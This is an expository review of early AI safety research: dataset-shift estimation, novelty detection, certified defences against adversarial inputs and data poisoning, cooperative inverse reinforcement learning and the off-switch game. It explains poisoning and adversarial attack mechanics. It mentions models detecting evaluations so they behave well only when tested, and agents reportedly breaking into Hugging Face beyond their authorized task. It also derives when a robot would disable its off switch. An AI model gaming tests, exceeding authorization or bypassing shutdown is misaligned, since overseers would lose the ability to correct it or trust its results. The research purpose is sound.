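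To test this, Steinhardt and Liang built images of handwritten digits that satisfied their assumption. For each image, they chose a digit, picked three random pictures of it, and took every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images, then tested it on others with increasingly distorted brightness. Their estimate of the model's error, made from 10,000 unlabelled test images, stayed close to the true error. They also retrained the model on the distorted images, still without labels. The retrained model did about as well as one trained on labelled images of the same kind when the distortion was strong, but worse than the original model when it was slight.

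These experiments confirm that the mathematics works when the assumption holds, but not that the assumption holds for ordinary data, where it often won't. Suppose all three sign programs have 90% accuracy on clear photographs, with independent errors, but snow hides the sign in 10% of photographs and there all three give the same wrong answer. Their true accuracy is 81%. The average product for every pair is 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.676, which gives *a* = 0.82 and an estimated accuracy of 91%. Three equations in three unknowns fit perfectly, so nobody could tell from the data that the estimate is ten points too high. The error comes from the snowy photographs, which are the kind of unfamiliar data that would lead somebody to use the method.

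Steinhardt and Liang regard this assumption as the most restrictive part of their work. They offer a partial remedy for classes with subtypes, such as two ways of writing a 4, where the views need only be independent given the subtype. They leave open how much dependence the method can tolerate.

### Detecting new categories

A model's average error rate can't show whether a car using it will misread a particular sign. Dietterich's project, which received $200,000, was about recognising individual inputs of a kind that was absent from a model's training data. A standard classifier can't do this. If it learned to sort images into a thousand categories, it will assign a picture of anything else to one of them.

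The team first tested conformal prediction, in which a classifier outputs a set of labels that should contain the right one in, say, 95% of cases. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, reports that it worked very well on familiar classes. But when the team gave new classes to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, more training data made it more confident that the new classes were familiar. A deep network trained on ten kinds of everyday photograph had similar trouble with sprites from the video game NetHack.

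Dietterich's team then looked for a good anomaly detector, a program that scores how unusual an input is. They rebuilt their benchmark problems, dropped the ones where no detector could do better than chance, and tested a wider range of algorithms. The best was Isolation Forest, which cuts the data at random places and counts the cuts needed to separate one example from the rest. If a thousand readings lie between 0 and 10 and one is 100, the first random cut isolates the 100 about 90% of the time. One-class support vector machines and a related method did worst, and the others performed about equally well. The detectors needed surprisingly few examples, 500 to 2,000, and then got worse with more, which the team could not yet explain.

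A detector still needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm, but there are no labelled examples of unforeseen categories to test it on. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to set the threshold without them. Dietterich was a co-author, and the paper acknowledges grants from FLI. Its motivating example is a survey of freshwater insects in which the samples will include species the classifier was not trained on, which the paper calls aliens.

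The method requires two data sets: a clean one with only the known species, and an unlabelled mixture in which a share α of the insects are aliens. Someone has to know α, or at least an upper limit on it. If F₀, Fₐ and Fₘ are the shares of known insects, aliens and the mixture that score below a given threshold, then

Fₘ = (1 − α)F₀ + αFₐ, so Fₐ = (Fₘ − (1 − α)F₀) / α

A mixture of 10,000 insects with α = 10% contains 9,000 known insects and 1,000 aliens. Suppose 5% of the clean set and 1,400 insects in the mixture score above some threshold. About 450 of the 1,400 should be known insects (5% of 9,000), so about 950 are aliens. The threshold therefore catches about 95% of the aliens, although nobody has identified one. This calculation works however bad the detector is. A detector that assigned scores at random would have to raise an alarm for 95% of all insects to catch 95% of the aliens.

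With finite samples all these shares are estimates. Liu and colleagues prove that if each data set has more than

n = ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the method detects at least 1 − q − ε of the aliens. Here q is the share that the user is willing to miss and ε is an allowance for sampling error. The table applies the formula with q = 2% and with ε and δ at 5%, so that the guarantee is 93%. The last column gives the average result over 100 simulations, in which both data sets had only 10,000 examples.

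| Share of aliens (α) | Examples required in each set | Aliens detected with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34.6 million | 93.2% |
| 5% | 1.3 million | 96.5% |
| 10% | 315,000 | 97.5% |
| 20% | 71,000 | 97.7% |

The theorem is very conservative, at least on this artificial data, but detection did fail with very small samples. With 100 examples and α = 1%, the mixture contains one alien on average, and the detection rate fell to 71%.

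The practical obstacle is false alarms. On six standard data sets, with a target of 95%, the method raised a false alarm for between 3.6% and 26.9% of familiar examples, and the rates on images were higher. A biologist might be willing to recheck one known insect in twenty, but a car that assessed one object per second and stopped for 5% of the familiar ones would stop about three times a minute. Overstating α preserves the guarantee, provided that aliens tend to score higher than known examples, but it increases false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overstated α by at most one percentage point, the false alarm rate rose by between 1 and 34 points. They had no method for finding a guaranteed upper limit on α from the data.

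The guarantee also requires future aliens to come from the same source as those in the mixture, though their share of the data may change. It covers a new beetle that was already turning up in the samples, but not the first snow-covered sign if the mixture was collected in July, or, as Liu and colleagues point out, an input designed by an attacker. The method therefore handles unknowns that are already in the mixture but haven't been noticed, which is useful but narrower than the phrase "unknown unknowns" suggests.

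Even when an alarm is correct, the system still needs a way to respond. Dietterich told Kumar that "removing energy from the system" is generally a good idea, so a car might slow down and pull over. He also conceded that no response is right in every case, since braking hard may cause an accident if the unfamiliar object is a sheet of snow. His caution still seems a better default than Fulton and Platzer's choice to give the learner more freedom after an alarm.

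### Refusing to guess

In *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, a talk at an FLI workshop, Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2017) questioned machine learning's usual requirement of a low average error on test data. A model that errs on 1% of inputs meets that requirement, but they warned that an agent trying to maximise something could drive a system into that 1%. If a planner uses a model to rate 1,000 routes and the model wildly overrates ten of them, the planner will very probably choose one of those ten, because it picks the route with the highest rating. This can happen even if conditions stay the same and nobody attacks the model, because the planner's own search changes which inputs matter.

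One alternative in the talk lets the model output "don't know". Fereshte Khani's version assumes that some rule of the chosen form makes no errors, and it answers only if all the rules that fit the training data agree. Suppose the only training example is a receipt on which an apple and a banana cost 3 together. Two apples and two bananas must cost 6, whatever the separate prices are. One apple could cost anything from 0 to 3, so the model should output "don't know". Checking every rule that fits takes too long, so the program picks two at random and outputs "don't know" if they disagree. However, a single wrong label in the training data can exclude the true rule or leave no rule that fits.

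Ziebart's approach tolerates noisier data. In his project summary, he notes that "I don't know" is often a safe answer, and that the usual statistical models become overconfident where new data differ most from the old. He told the Future of Life Institute that these models "tend to assume" future data will resemble past data. He proposed instead to consider the worst case that still matches everything observed so far.

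The question can be set up as a game. An imaginary opponent chooses the labels of the new data so as to make the predictor's loss as large as possible, but must reproduce certain averages from the training data. The predictor chooses the probabilities that lose least against this opponent. Anqi Liu and Ziebart had already worked out a solution in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (2014), before the grant. For the log loss, the probability of label y for input x is proportional to

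exp( r(x) · θ·f(x, y) ), where r(x) = p_train(x) / p_new(x)

The features f and learned weights θ give each label a score, as in an ordinary classifier, but here each score is multiplied by r(x), the input's frequency in training divided by its frequency now. Suppose "stop sign" scores 4 points more than "not a stop sign". If the input is equally common in both data sets, r is 1 and the probability of a stop sign is 98%. If it was a tenth as common in training, r is 0.1 and the probability falls to 60%. For an input that never appeared in training, r is zero and the prediction is an even split, since the opponent could choose either label there.

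This reverses the standard correction for shifted data, which gives more weight to training examples that are rare in the training set but common in the new data. Under that correction, one odd photograph can count as much as a hundred others and skew the whole model towards it, whereas Ziebart's predictor makes less certain predictions.

Estimating r(x) is a serious practical difficulty. For photographs, where practically every input is unique, it may be as hard as the original problem. The approach also assumes *covariate shift*, in which inputs may become more or less common but their relation to the labels stays the same. That is reasonable for snow, because a stop sign under snow is still a stop sign, but it fails if the car crosses a border and the same sign means something else. And if the new data differ a lot from the old, a properly cautious model will mostly assign equal probability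 to each label. Those outputs accurately reflect its uncertainty but don't help in deciding whether to brake.

Training labels may be ambiguous. The Future of Life Institute's *How AI Handles Uncertainty* (2018) illustrates this with a photograph of a partly hidden person. People reasonably disagree about whether the box marking the person's position should include the hidden torso and legs, but a standard training set records one answer as correct.

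### Did the φ clause already cover this?

The priorities document's short-term example of a validity failure is a vacuum cleaner with the wrong requirement ψ. The grant holders instead studied failures of the assumption φ about the environment, which they treated as a statistical problem. They asked how inaccurate a model has become on new data, which inputs are unlike any it was trained on, and how confident its predictions for those inputs should be.

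In the document's defense, φ logically covers all of this already, since "the new data resemble the training data" is an assumption about the environment. Steinhardt and Liang come close to saying so. They want learning systems to have "contracts", as ordinary software does, which would guarantee that the estimated error is near the true error if a stated condition holds.

But the clause contains no research problem that a statistician could start on. Since φ is nearly always a little false for a learned model, the useful work replaced it with an assumption that was weaker or easier to check. Steinhardt and Liang assume independent views, Liu and colleagues a representative mixture, and Ziebart a stable relation between inputs and labels. These assumptions can also be false, as the examples of the snow, the July mixture and the foreign road sign show. However, a user who knows something about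 insects or road signs has a fair chance of judging them, but can rarely judge whether two sets of photographs came from the same source.

Researchers had studied dataset shift, abstention and agreement between classifiers for decades before the grant competition, and Ziebart already had his method. The grants mainly gave this work a place within AI safety. Dietterich told Kumar that the big risk is "that we build the wrong system, and so it does the wrong thing", which is close to Boehm's second question.

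### Large language models

In *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) reviewed progress since 2016 on anomaly detection with deep networks and on detecting near misses. He listed learning that does not depend on a particular data distribution as a future direction.

Unfamiliar inputs are hard to define for a large language model because its training text covers so much of what people have written. Researchers therefore tend to ask a more practical question, whether a model can detect when its answer is likely to be wrong. Adam Kalai and three colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual tests discourage models from expressing uncertainty. If a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. They suggest stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting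 t/(1 − t) points for an error. At t = 75% the deduction is three points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

OpenAI's announcement of the paper compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. Ranking the models by accuracy would put the older one first. The comparison suggests that training can make a model much better at declining, with almost no loss of right answers.

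More capable models don't automatically learn this. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models in *AbstentionBench* (2025) on questions that have no good answer, for example because the premise is false or necessary information is missing. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models an average of 24% worse at declining to answer, even in mathematics and science.

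Another approach is to ask several language models and trust them when they agree, which is a modern application of Steinhardt and Liang's idea. It requires the models to err independently. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that when two models were both wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options, random errors would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Agreement among today's models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and may become weaker as they improve. All three studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their exact figures probably don't apply to the models of late 2026.

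Dietterich wanted systems to detect changes in their inputs so that they could behave more cautiously, but developers may not want a model to notice whether it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. A model that can tell the difference could behave well only when tested, and developers would then learn little from the test result about how it behaves in ordinary use.

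## Security: guarantees against manipulated inputs

The short-term security heading in the 2015 priorities covered bugs, intrusions and which networked systems to trust. An attacker may be able to manipulate a learned model by altering its inputs, as with the stickers on the stop sign, or its training data, without needing a bug or a password. In both cases the software runs exactly as its programmers intended.

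FLI helped fund two early attempts to prove limits on such attacks. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) dealt with altered training data and acknowledges an FLI grant. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) dealt with altered inputs. Its conference version also acknowledges an FLI award, although a copy posted online omits it.

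Neither paper names the project that funded it, but it was presumably Liang's, which was about models applied to unfamiliar data. In the abstract published by the Future of Life Institute, Liang proposed to train models for the worst case within a "safe" family of conditions, with changing users and failed sensors in mind. Both papers take a similar approach, except that an opponent chooses the conditions.

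### The attacker and the worst case

By 2017 defenders and attackers were in an arms race. One group would propose a way to protect a network and show that it stopped the known attacks, and then another group would break it with a stronger one. Stronger attacks broke the early form of training on altered images that Goodfellow and his co-authors had proposed. A **certified defence** is a training method with a proven upper bound on the error that any attack of a given kind can cause. It is meant to end the arms race, at least for that kind of attack.

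Raghunathan and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the network, including its weights. The attacker may change every pixel in an image by up to ε. The main results use ε = 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white.

The worst such attack is hard to compute. Exact methods like Reluplex could take hours for a single image, even on a network with a few hundred units. Running a known attack is quick, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error, because a better attack may exist. The software Rubinstein proposed in his FLI project would have had the same limitation, since it searched for successful attacks by optimisation.

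Training against a lower bound on the error can also go wrong, because it can reduce the measured error by finding weights that make the measurement too low. In several failed defences, the network's score barely changed right next to each training image but rose sharply a little further away. An attack that chose its direction from the slope at the image therefore failed, while a better attack succeeded. Training against an upper bound has the opposite effect. Weights for which the bound is too pessimistic make the network look worse than it is, so training tends to move away from them.

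### Deriving the bound

Take a network that has to tell two classes apart, and let f(x) be the score of the wrong class minus the score of the right one. The attack succeeds if it makes f positive. For a linear classifier, the most an attacker can add to f is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the panda attack. A neural network has no fixed weights on its pixels, but the gradient ∇f plays their part, and it varies from one image to the next. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore take the largest gradient anywhere in the region the attacker can reach:

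f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε · max ‖∇f‖₁

Here ‖∇f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The reasoning is the same as for a walker, who can't climb more than the length of the walk times the steepest slope in the area, whether or not the ground is flat at the start.

Finding the largest gradient is still too hard in general, so they consider only networks with one hidden layer. In such a network, the image affects the gradient only by determining which hidden units are active. They ignore the image and allow every combination of active and inactive units, including combinations that no image could produce. With 500 units there are 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁰, and finding the one with the largest gradient resembles MAXCUT, a problem with no known efficient exact method.

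There is a well-known way to approximate MAXCUT, though. Instead of a list of on-or-off choices, the program works with a matrix P that records how each pair of choices goes together. It then drops the requirement that P must come from an actual list of choices, and keeps only some conditions that every such matrix satisfies. The result is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve:

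f(x′) ≤ f(x) + (ε/4) · max ⟨M, P⟩

M is built from the network's weights, and ⟨M, P⟩ is the sum of the products of the two matrices' matching entries. The maximum now covers more possibilities, so it can be too high but never too low.

The last term does not involve the image, so it only has to be computed once for each pair of classes. Suppose it is 2 for misreading a 3 as an 8. Then every picture of a 3 that scores more than 2 points higher as a "3" than as an "8" is safe from that mistake.

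The bound can be too loose. Suppose two hidden units respond to the same pixel and always switch on together. When the pixel brightens by one unit, one of them raises f by 3 and the other lowers it by 2, so f rises by 1. The bound also allows for the first unit being on while the second is off, which gives a rise of at least 3. If f is −0.2 and ε is 0.1, an attacker can raise f only to −0.1, but the bound reaches at least +0.1. The image therefore gets no certificate, even though no attack on it can succeed.

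### Training against it

Ordinary training makes the right class win by a large margin, but does not keep the last term small. Raghunathan and colleagues add that term to the quantity that training minimises. Solving a semidefinite program after every adjustment of the weights would take far too long, so they use its *dual*, a second problem in which any candidate solution gives a valid upper bound. Training improves the candidate and the weights together. If it stops early, the certificate is weaker but still valid. Each adjustment mainly requires computing the largest eigenvalue of a few matrices, which is fast.

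The test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a network with 500 hidden units. The network misread 4.2% of the unaltered test images. The certificate shows that no attack within the limit of 0.1 can raise the error above 35%, because at least 6,500 of the 10,000 test images have a proof that the network will read them correctly under any such attack. A strong known attack reached an error of about 15%, so the true worst case lies between about 15% and 35%.

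Zico Kolter and Eric Wong independently developed a similar defence based on linear programs, and trained a network of the same design for comparison.

| Network trained against | Error under a strong attack | Semidefinite bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| The linear bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

The network trained on the linear bound has the better guarantee but does worse under the actual attack. The figures cannot establish which network is more robust, but they do show that each bound is nearly useless on a network that was not trained for it. Raghunathan and colleagues found the same problem with a network trained on attacks in the usual way. The strong attack caused an error of only 11%, but the certified bound on the error was far higher.

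They draw an analogy with software. Most properties of arbitrary programs are impossible to decide, but programmers can write programs in ways that make their properties provable, and perhaps engineers can train networks that way too. This is a good answer to the complaint that neural networks are too messy to verify, but it doesn't help someone who has bought a network instead of training it.

Later work partly removed that restriction. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gave a tighter bound that applies to any network of ReLU units, and obtained meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without that bound. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) used a slightly simplified version of the attack to prove that a semidefinite certificate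 is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions, and to explain why it is usually too pessimistic for several layers.

### Poisoned training data

Many systems learn from what their users submit, so an attacker may be able to add training examples just by opening an account. Steinhardt and colleagues model this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker sees the clean training set and knows how the defence works. It then adds false examples, equal in number to a fraction ε of the clean ones, but can't change the existing ones. The defender removes examples that look abnormal and trains a classifier on the rest.

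Their bound relies on the fact that a loss, the penalty for a bad prediction, is never negative. Adding poisoned examples to the sum can therefore only increase it, and the total loss on all the examples is at least the loss on the clean ones. For any choice of the classifier's weights θ, the worst case is then at most about

average loss on the clean data + ε × the largest loss on any example that passes the filter

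If ε is 30%, the average clean loss is 0.03, and the worst example that passes the filter has a loss of 0.2, the bound is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. Under the loss the researchers use, every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the classifier can be wrong on at most about 9% of the data. An algorithm searches for the θ that minimizes this bound. It also produces a set of poisoned examples, so the researchers can compare the guarantee with a real attack.

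The filter removes examples that are too far from the average of their class. In the first experiments, Steinhardt and colleagues gave it the true averages, which no real defender would have. On two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, no attack they tried caused more than 4% error, even with 30% poisoned data. The certified limits on error were 7% and 10%.

Text was much easier to attack. Poisoning a set of 25,000 IMDB film reviews by adding 750 false ones, or 3%, raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain almost 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether the writer liked the film, so an attacker has many ways to construct harmful examples that still pass the filter.

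A real defender has to estimate the averages from data that may already contain poison. Suppose 100 clean values average 0 and the filter rejects anything more than 10 away from the average. The filter should reject a value of 13. If the attacker adds thirty values of 13, however, the average moves to 390/130 = 3, and all thirty pass because they are exactly 10 away. In the experiments, 30% poison raised the error on 1s and 7s from 1% to 40% when the filter learned from the poisoned data, but the task was still safe with 5% or less.

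"Certified" has a weaker meaning here than for altered images. The bound is approximate because it assumes that performance on the training data carries over to new data and that the filter doesn't remove much that matters. It also requires a type of loss that deep networks don't have, and a clean data set to compute it from. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a system in use.

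Filters of this sort proved vulnerable to stronger attacks, as the title of *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) indicates. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) belongs to another line of work, which gets its guarantees from voting. In the simplest version, an engineer splits the training data into 100 parts, trains a separate model on each and takes the majority vote. Each poisoned example ends up in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the vote is 70 to 30 for "stop sign", 19 poisoned examples can't change the result. This works for any type of model, including deep networks, but each model learns from only a hundredth of the data and will usually be less accurate.

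### Fuxin Li's project

Li's FLI project started from the same weakness as the certified defences. Its main aim, according to his abstract, was to predict whether the network would get each new image wrong, rather than to prevent the errors.

Li planned to study why training succeeds, for example how the results depend on the number of images a network processes between adjustments. Photographs of real objects make up a very small portion of all possible arrays of pixels. Li treated that portion as a kind of curved surface on which a trained network is effective, and also planned to estimate how far a new image lies from it. A robot could then refuse to act on an image that was too far away.

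This seems promising for accidents, like a dirty lens or an unfamiliar object, but less so against a deliberate attacker, who can look for an image that fools both the network and the distance estimate. Raghunathan and colleagues cite 2017 work by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who found that strong attacks could get past essentially every known method for detecting adversarial examples. FLI's selection of 43 publications from the programme includes none by Li, so it is hard to tell how far he got.

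### What a certificate leaves out

In the terms of the 2015 research priorities, a certified defence is a verification theorem. Here, the environment assumption φ is that nobody changes any pixel by more than 0.1, and the requirement ψ is that the error stays below 35%. An attacker has no reason to stay within that limit, and the theorem guarantees nothing about larger changes.

Many harmless-looking changes exceed the certificate's per-pixel limit. Moving a handwritten digit one pixel to the left is hardly noticeable to a person, but it turns some black pixels along the digit's edges white, a change of up to 1.0, or ten times the limit. The certificate also doesn't cover a sticker on a stop sign, which changes a few pixels a lot and leaves the others alone.

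The certificate also covers only the stability of the network's answer. For a new image that nobody has labelled, it can show that the network would give the same answer for every image within the limit. This rules out an attacker who stayed within the limit as the cause of the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. For example, the road-sign reader trained on summer photographs could have a valid certificate for a snow-covered sign that it misreads.

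Scale is another obstacle. For the digits, the matrix P has 1,285 rows, one for each of the 784 pixels and 500 hidden units, plus one extra. A colour photograph of the size usually fed to ImageNet networks has about 150,000 pixel values, so the matrix would need more than 150,000 rows even for a network with one hidden layer. Kolter and Wong's linear method extended to four layers. It clearly improved the certified error on the same easy digit task, lowering it to 8.4% according to the conference paper, or 5.7% according to the online copy.

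Some researchers doubted that small pixel changes were the right problem to study. Justin Gilmer, Goodfellow and three colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that real attackers seldom need their changes to be invisible. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. A spammer can rewrite the whole message, as long as the recipient still gets the advertisement.

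Raghunathan and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They call the pixel limit a "proxy" for changes that people can't see, and say they use it because nobody knew how to build an accurate image classifier that was robust even in this simple case. This is a fair defence of the research, since engineers who can't handle an attacker bound by one simple rule are unlikely to handle an unrestricted one. But success under that rule might not carry over to anything else, so it is a poor reason to trust a certified system on the road.

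A better reply is that the method does not depend on this particular rule. An engineer who can describe another set of changes mathematically, such as small rotations, can try to bound the worst case over that set and train against the bound. But many sets are hard to describe. Nobody has a formula for every image that a person would still recognise as a stop sign, which is the specification problem discussed under validity.

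The problem is worse for text, where adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Defences for language models in 2025 and 2026 mostly combined training, filters and monitoring to make attacks harder and rarer, but they had no proven limit on how often a determined attacker would succeed.

### AI systems as attackers

The 2015 security section was considerably better on how AI would affect the security of ordinary computers. Russell and colleagues thought attackers would probably use machine learning, and in the long-term half of the document they wrote that AI-based cyberattacks "may be extremely effective". They left open whether AI would make security easier or harder overall. But they thought the contest seemed to favour defenders from a cryptographic perspective, and saw this as a reason to invest in defence.

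By 2026 the first prediction had come true. That August, OpenAI reported that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a July test of their cyber abilities.

This is very close to what Russell and colleagues meant by attacks from "within" a system. They thought engineers might have to design an AI system and its container together, and they expected tools for detecting anomalies to help, but in this case the container failed.

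The short-term definition of security fits the incident badly because it covers manipulation by unauthorized *parties*. OpenAI had started these agents itself and given them a task, but it had not authorized what they did next.

A certificate for an image classifier would have made no difference in the Hugging Face break-in. The older-looking goals under the 2015 heading, such as removing exploitable bugs and keeping a fault in one component from spreading to the next, would have been more relevant. It is less clear that defenders have the advantage over attackers, and one successful break-in can't settle the question. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in a company's code before an attacker does, but they have to repair every serious weakness, while an attacker may need only one.

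## Control: learning human preferences and accepting shutdown

The priorities document's short-term discussion of control covers a driver who has to take the wheel back from a car and a soldier who supervises a weapon. FLI's technical grants mostly went to the long-term problem, in which a machine might have reason to stop people from switching it off. None of the competition's four control projects was about drivers. Veloso's came closest, because a person who knows why a robot did something can correct it sooner.

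Heather Roff's project on autonomous weapons was the main exception. Russell and colleagues cite two of her papers when asking how to define "meaningful human control" over weapons, and they thank her for comments on the draft. FLI then funded her to study the question. A useful definition would have to exclude, for example, an operator who approves every target a computer suggests without time to look at any of them. Defining the term is largely a matter of law and military procedure, so it made sense to fund the work outside computer science.

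The long-term control problem is closely tied to validity. If engineers can't write down the right requirement ψ, as with the vacuum cleaner, they could build a machine that learns it from people. A machine that is still learning what people want also has a reason to accept correction, since the correction is evidence about ψ. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed both ideas in 2016 with his advisers Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell.

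Both resulting papers acknowledge FLI, though neither names a project. The money almost certainly came from Russell's grant, since he promised "a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning" in the abstract FLI published. The first paper also acknowledges DARPA, one of the funders that FLI had expected to reject the kind of work FLI wanted to support.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

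Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, and the priorities document suggests it as a way for machines to learn values. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out two flaws in this approach. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the reward function it infers will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot a permanent goal of maximising the *person's* reward, whatever that turns out to be.

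The second flaw is harder to fix. The standard method assumes that the person acts as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were watching. But making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach someone to do it. A good teacher would slow down, show where the spare coffee is and explain what happens if the pot stays on the hot plate.

They therefore describe the situation as a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. The rules don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both have reason to, because doing so raises their shared reward.

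In the paper's example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly more valuable. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so a human who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot then infers only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is 0.25, and it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. The human's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

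The same reasoning gives the exact range of θ in which teaching is worthwhile. Making one of each, followed by 50 more of each, is worth 51. Making two staples, followed by 90 more, is worth 92(1 − θ), which is less than 51 whenever θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the human should make one of each for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92. A robot that assumes its teacher is just doing the job efficiently would expect this only when θ is exactly 0.5, so this usual assumption about demonstrations is wrong for a sensible teacher.

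To test this on a larger problem, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors simulated a robot that learns which parts of a grid are valuable. For each of 500 randomly chosen reward functions, they compared an efficient demonstration with one computed to be instructive. The efficient demonstrations went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The instructive ones led to clearly better results. But a program produced all the demonstrations, and human teachers may be less systematic.

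A more basic limitation of the theory is that the best pair of strategies assumes the human and the robot can agree in advance on what each action will mean, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". Computation is also a problem, although the game is much easier to solve than most games with hidden information because only θ is hidden. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solves larger versions, including a cooking task with three ingredients and a varying number of recipes, but still describes the method as far from ready for the real world.

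*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what a robot can learn about a person's preferences just by watching. Suppose a person either wants the red mug or is equally happy with the red mug or the blue one, and the robot considers these two possibilities equally likely. The person takes the red mug. Someone who wanted it would always take it, and someone who didn't care would take it half the time, so the robot should now be two-thirds sure that the person wants the red mug. Even a perfectly rational person can't make the robot certain with that one choice. A person who knows that the robot is learning could do better by deliberately pushing the blue mug away.

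### The off-switch game

The priorities document warned that a machine with almost any task has reason to avoid being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would prefer not to disable its off switch.

The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but isn't sure how good the action is.

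Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.2 to its being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the human knows which case is true and decides rationally, she allows the good action and stops the bad one. Waiting for her decision is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average. Leaving the off switch working therefore gains the robot 4, because the human will use it only when the action would do harm.

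Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors prove that this holds in general. With a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because the human's choice gives the robot free information about whether the action is good. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A switch tripped by lightning gives no such information, because lightning is no more likely to strike when the action is bad. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

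Real people are somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability q in either case. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.2 × 20 × q = 8 − 12q

This exceeds 4 only while q is below one third. The robot becomes much less tolerant of human error as it grows more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Robot waits if q is below |
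|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain what the human wants has nothing to learn from her, so even a tiny chance that she shuts it down by mistake gives it a reason to bypass her.

A constant error rate is probably too pessimistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. In their model, the human allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. If β is 10 in the first example, she wrongly blocks the good action 27% of the time but allows the bad one only 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, and the robot still waits. If β is 20, waiting is worth about 3.9, and the robot no longer waits.

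It isn't always bad for a machine to ignore its off switch. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should certainly not offer the child a large red button. This reverses the handover problem in the short-term text, because the car is more competent than the passenger. But a machine that overestimates its own competence would also ignore any adult who tried to switch it off.

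Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't propose anything useful. Extra uncertainty also does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from. The simple game also ignores the time the human spends answering questions. If each question takes human time worth 1, waiting in the first example is worth 7 − 12q, and the robot waits only while q is below a quarter.

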